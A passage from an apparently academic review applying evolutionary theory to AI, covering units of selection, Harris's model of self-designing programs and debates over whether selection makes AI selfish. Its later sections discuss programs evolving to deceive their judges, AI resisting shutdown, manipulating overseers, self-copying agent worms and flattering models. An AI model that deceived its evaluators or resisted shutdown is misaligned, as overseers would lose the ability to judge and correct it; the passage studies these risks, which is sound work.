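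Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, is the most exact about the unit, which is a program that designs its own successors. Each program n has a fitness f(n), the computing power that people allot to its descendants, and a probability Q(m, n) of proposing program m as its successor. If y(n) is the amount of program n in one generation, the amount of program m in the next is

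next y(m) = Σ Q(m, n) × f(n) × y(n)

where the sum runs over all programs n. People control f but not Q.

A program's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the average factor by which its line grows in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is three times the size of B's, but after five generations B's line leads by 16 to 3. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's pooled score, the lineage exponent measures a program by its descendants.

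Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because programs may design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the best reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. Locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population. Hintze's populations also froze, but at mediocre scores, probably because unlocked programs soon die out in a population of 100, while Harris's equations never lose a rare type completely, so unlocked programs keep searching.

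Harris's programs are strings of bits, so weights, harness and memory would all be parts of one unit. Each program has a single parent, and his model doesn't allow merging or partial reuse. These assumptions fit the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents fairly well, but not DeepSeek's distilled models, which have two sources.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) allows for many units. Its definition covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that the paper's examples include selection among system prompts, full models and user prompts. These don't reproduce together, since a prompt can spread without the weights being copied. *Evolvable AI* also proposes to "treat model variants as genetic material", which makes the variant the replicator for regulatory purposes. Rana and Singh (2026), in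 *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would instead have regulators assess the whole agentic system around a model. In the replication tests, a package of weights, software and prompt copied itself across four countries, which supports their view.

### Patterns in the weights

Some writers take the unit to be smaller than a model. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that the replicator consists of the traits and patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy a model, and "isn't the whole model". The model would then be a vehicle, as the organism is for Dawkins.

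Dawkins chose genes as the unit of selection because sexual reproduction breaks up larger combinations, but people usually copy a weight file whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that genes that are nearly always inherited together can't count as separate replicators, because they don't behave as separate units in reproduction. Likewise, ten thousand copies of a file contain ten thousand copies of every pattern in it, so counting the patterns separately explains nothing more.

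The proposal becomes useful when patterns can separate, as when fine-tuning overwrites one and leaves another intact. Adapters are the clearest case, because people can copy an adapter on its own and load it with any copy of the base model.

It is much harder to say what would count as a copy of a pattern inside an ordinary weight file. Requiring nearly the same numbers in the same positions works for a model and its fine-tuned offspring, but not for networks trained separately, because the artificial neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, such arrangements, so two networks could contain the same pattern and match in hardly any position.

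Comparing behaviour avoids this problem but also counts similarities that aren't the result of copying. Two assistants may both flatter people because their companies each trained them on users' ratings, in which case neither pattern is a copy of the other. A copy has to do the same job as the original and do it because of the original.

bturtel cites subliminal learning as a way for traits to pass between models. Those experiments do trace a causal route from teacher to student, but they measure a preference, which the two might produce through quite different weights. To show that a pattern had replicated, researchers would have to find the weights responsible in the teacher, alter them and find a corresponding change in the student. Until someone does this, patterns are plausible replicators within a line of copied weights but only conjectural ones between separately trained models.

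### People and AI as one individual

Other biologists have proposed a unit larger than any AI system. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* examines whether people and AI could together become a new, higher-level unit of selection, as two microbes did when they merged to form the ancestor of animal and plant cells. The paper distinguishes this kind of major transition from the kind that only changes how living things store and transmit information.

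*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that they could, if growing interdependence integrated them into one individual "subject to selection at the collective level". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the argument, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists social influence, feedback loops and people's growing dependence on AI as early signs.

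All of these are signs that the partners affect each other, not that they reproduce together. The Hawaiian bobtail squid carries luminous bacteria that help hide it from predators, but every young squid has to collect its own from the sea. A squid and its bacteria may therefore interact with the environment as a unit without reproducing as one. Aphids, in contrast, pass the bacteria they depend on directly to their offspring.

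People who use AI are so far like the squid, because their children use whatever models companies offer at the time instead of inheriting their parents' assistants. Weights would also be hard to pass down a family, since GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT and a human generation takes more than twenty. An agent's memory would be easier to pass down. If parents forked their agent for each child, and the children later did the same, the memory would be passed down with the family. Selection among these human-agent pairs would still require differences in the agents' memories to affect how many children people had, or at least how many new pairs they founded.

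### Who benefits when a model pleases its users

Identifying the replicator and the interactor leaves open two questions that Elisabeth Lloyd separated from the others: what benefits from selection in the long run, and what displays the adaptations that selection produces. A group can succeed or fail as a whole without having evolved any feature for that purpose, although biologists often assume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an interactor must have adaptations of its own. Dawkins's answer to the first question is the replicator. He required a beneficiary to start the chain of causes that leads to its success, not merely to profit from the result.

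The answers differ even for a single trait, such as a manner that pleases users.

| Candidate | Does it display the trait? | What it gains when users are pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, in its conversations | Longer service and more server copies, but descendants only if someone trains from it |
| Model family | Only through its members | More derivatives, if developers choose models that users like |
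| Persona | Yes, as the character users meet | More copies of its text, sometimes on other companies' models |
| Developer | No, although it sells the trait | Customers and revenue, but no copies of itself |

In Dawkins's sense, the beneficiary is the replicator whose copies become more common. A model's weights are beneficiaries if their effects on users lead the company to make more copies of them. A developer also gains from a model that pleases users, as a farmer gains from a cow that gives a lot of milk, but the developer and the farmer aren't beneficiaries in this sense, because they aren't the replicators being copied.

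These gains can conflict. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o pleased its early testers but embarrassed OpenAI, which withdrew it. Users who moved a spiral persona to another company's model kept the persona going while GPT-4o lost a conversation. Feedback from GPT-4o's admirers shaped GPT-5.1, which may have benefited OpenAI's series of models but did not benefit GPT-4o's own weights.

Displaying a trait also does not make it an adaptation. GPT-4o acquired much of its manner through reinforcement learning during the development of a single model. If OpenAI then kept that version because people liked it, the manner was an adaptation only in the weaker sense that applies to the peppered moth's dark colour, which selection favoured but did not build up over generations. A pleasing manner that did build up over a model family's generations would be more like a finch's beak, but it would still be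 an adaptation of the family's members, just as beaks are adaptations of individual finches rather than of the species.

### From selection to self-interest

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it helps spread the AI's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. The paper also predicts behaviour that is selfish in the everyday sense, such as manipulating overseers, gathering power and avoiding deactivation.

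Boudry and Friederich object that selfish genes need not produce a selfish organism. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding, and this process meets Lewontin's conditions. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes use its floppy ears to manipulate breeders into making more copies of them, which would make the genes as selfish as any others but would not make the dog selfish. They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, which they say is true of AI. They don't mean that AI is therefore safe, since people have also bred dogs to attack.

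The inference can also fail without a breeder, depending on the unit. In Hendrycks's example, male lions spread their genes by killing cubs fathered by rivals, which lets them father more of their own. Persuading a user not to close a conversation would spread nothing, because the stored weights are the same either way. If operators prefer models that stop when told to, selection among weights will favour conversations that end on request, much as selection among animals favours body cells that die when they should. Selection favours resisting shutdown only if a thing's own survival affects how many copies follow. That could be true of a checkpoint in service, an agent whose memory nobody has backed up, or a lone copy of Qwen on a distant server.

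Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because deception doesn't affect its future propagation. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. Boudry is right about a single conversation, but his claim is too strong when applied to a checkpoint. Users' attachment to GPT-4o's manner kept it in ChatGPT for six more months, and a manner that misled them could have had the same effect.

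The strongest reply to the domestication argument is a result by Harris that assumes people control all reproduction. A program's fitness is the sum of its scores for real capability and for deceiving the people who judge it. Suppose one program scores 8 for capability and 0 for deception, while another scores 7 and 3. If every copy is exact and the two programs start with equal shares, the deceptive one makes up about 90 per cent of the population after ten generations, since (10/8)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. Harris proves that both traits approach their highest reachable values under the same conditions as before, provided they are inherited independently.

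This answers one of Boudry and Friederich's objections. They consider arguments from deception circular, since an AI must already have selfish motives in order to hide them. Harris's programs need no motives. Some look better to the judges than they are, and the judges select them by mistake, so controlling which programs reproduce doesn't protect people who can be fooled.

In this model, however, programs evolve skill at misleading judges, which is still some way from a drive to survive or dominate. The judges also never change their standards. Boudry and Friederich hold that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. OpenAI noticed the April version's flattery within days, but the flattery was conspicuous, and successful deception would be harder to spot. Harris suggests replacing human judgment with automated tests, which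 would stop rewarding programs for fooling people, although the programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can test only an AI's outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. Neither point settles whether selection produces self-interest, since breeding can go wrong in ways that don't benefit the organism. For example, bred potatoes have sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, makes a more relevant point: breeders usually select for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, whereas selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken people's control over it.

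Müller and colleagues also argue that deception could help AI systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, outside human control. As evidence that this is close, they cite Palisade's tests as cases of unauthorised self-copying, although Palisade had told the agents to copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve drives for self-preservation and dominance if they copied themselves and competed without supervision for many generations.

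Even then, a change that benefits one part of a system could harm another. Some copies of Guan and colleagues' worm were only harnesses that relied on weights held on another machine. A change that made these harnesses spread faster could succeed even if their queries overloaded that machine and prevented the weights from spreading.
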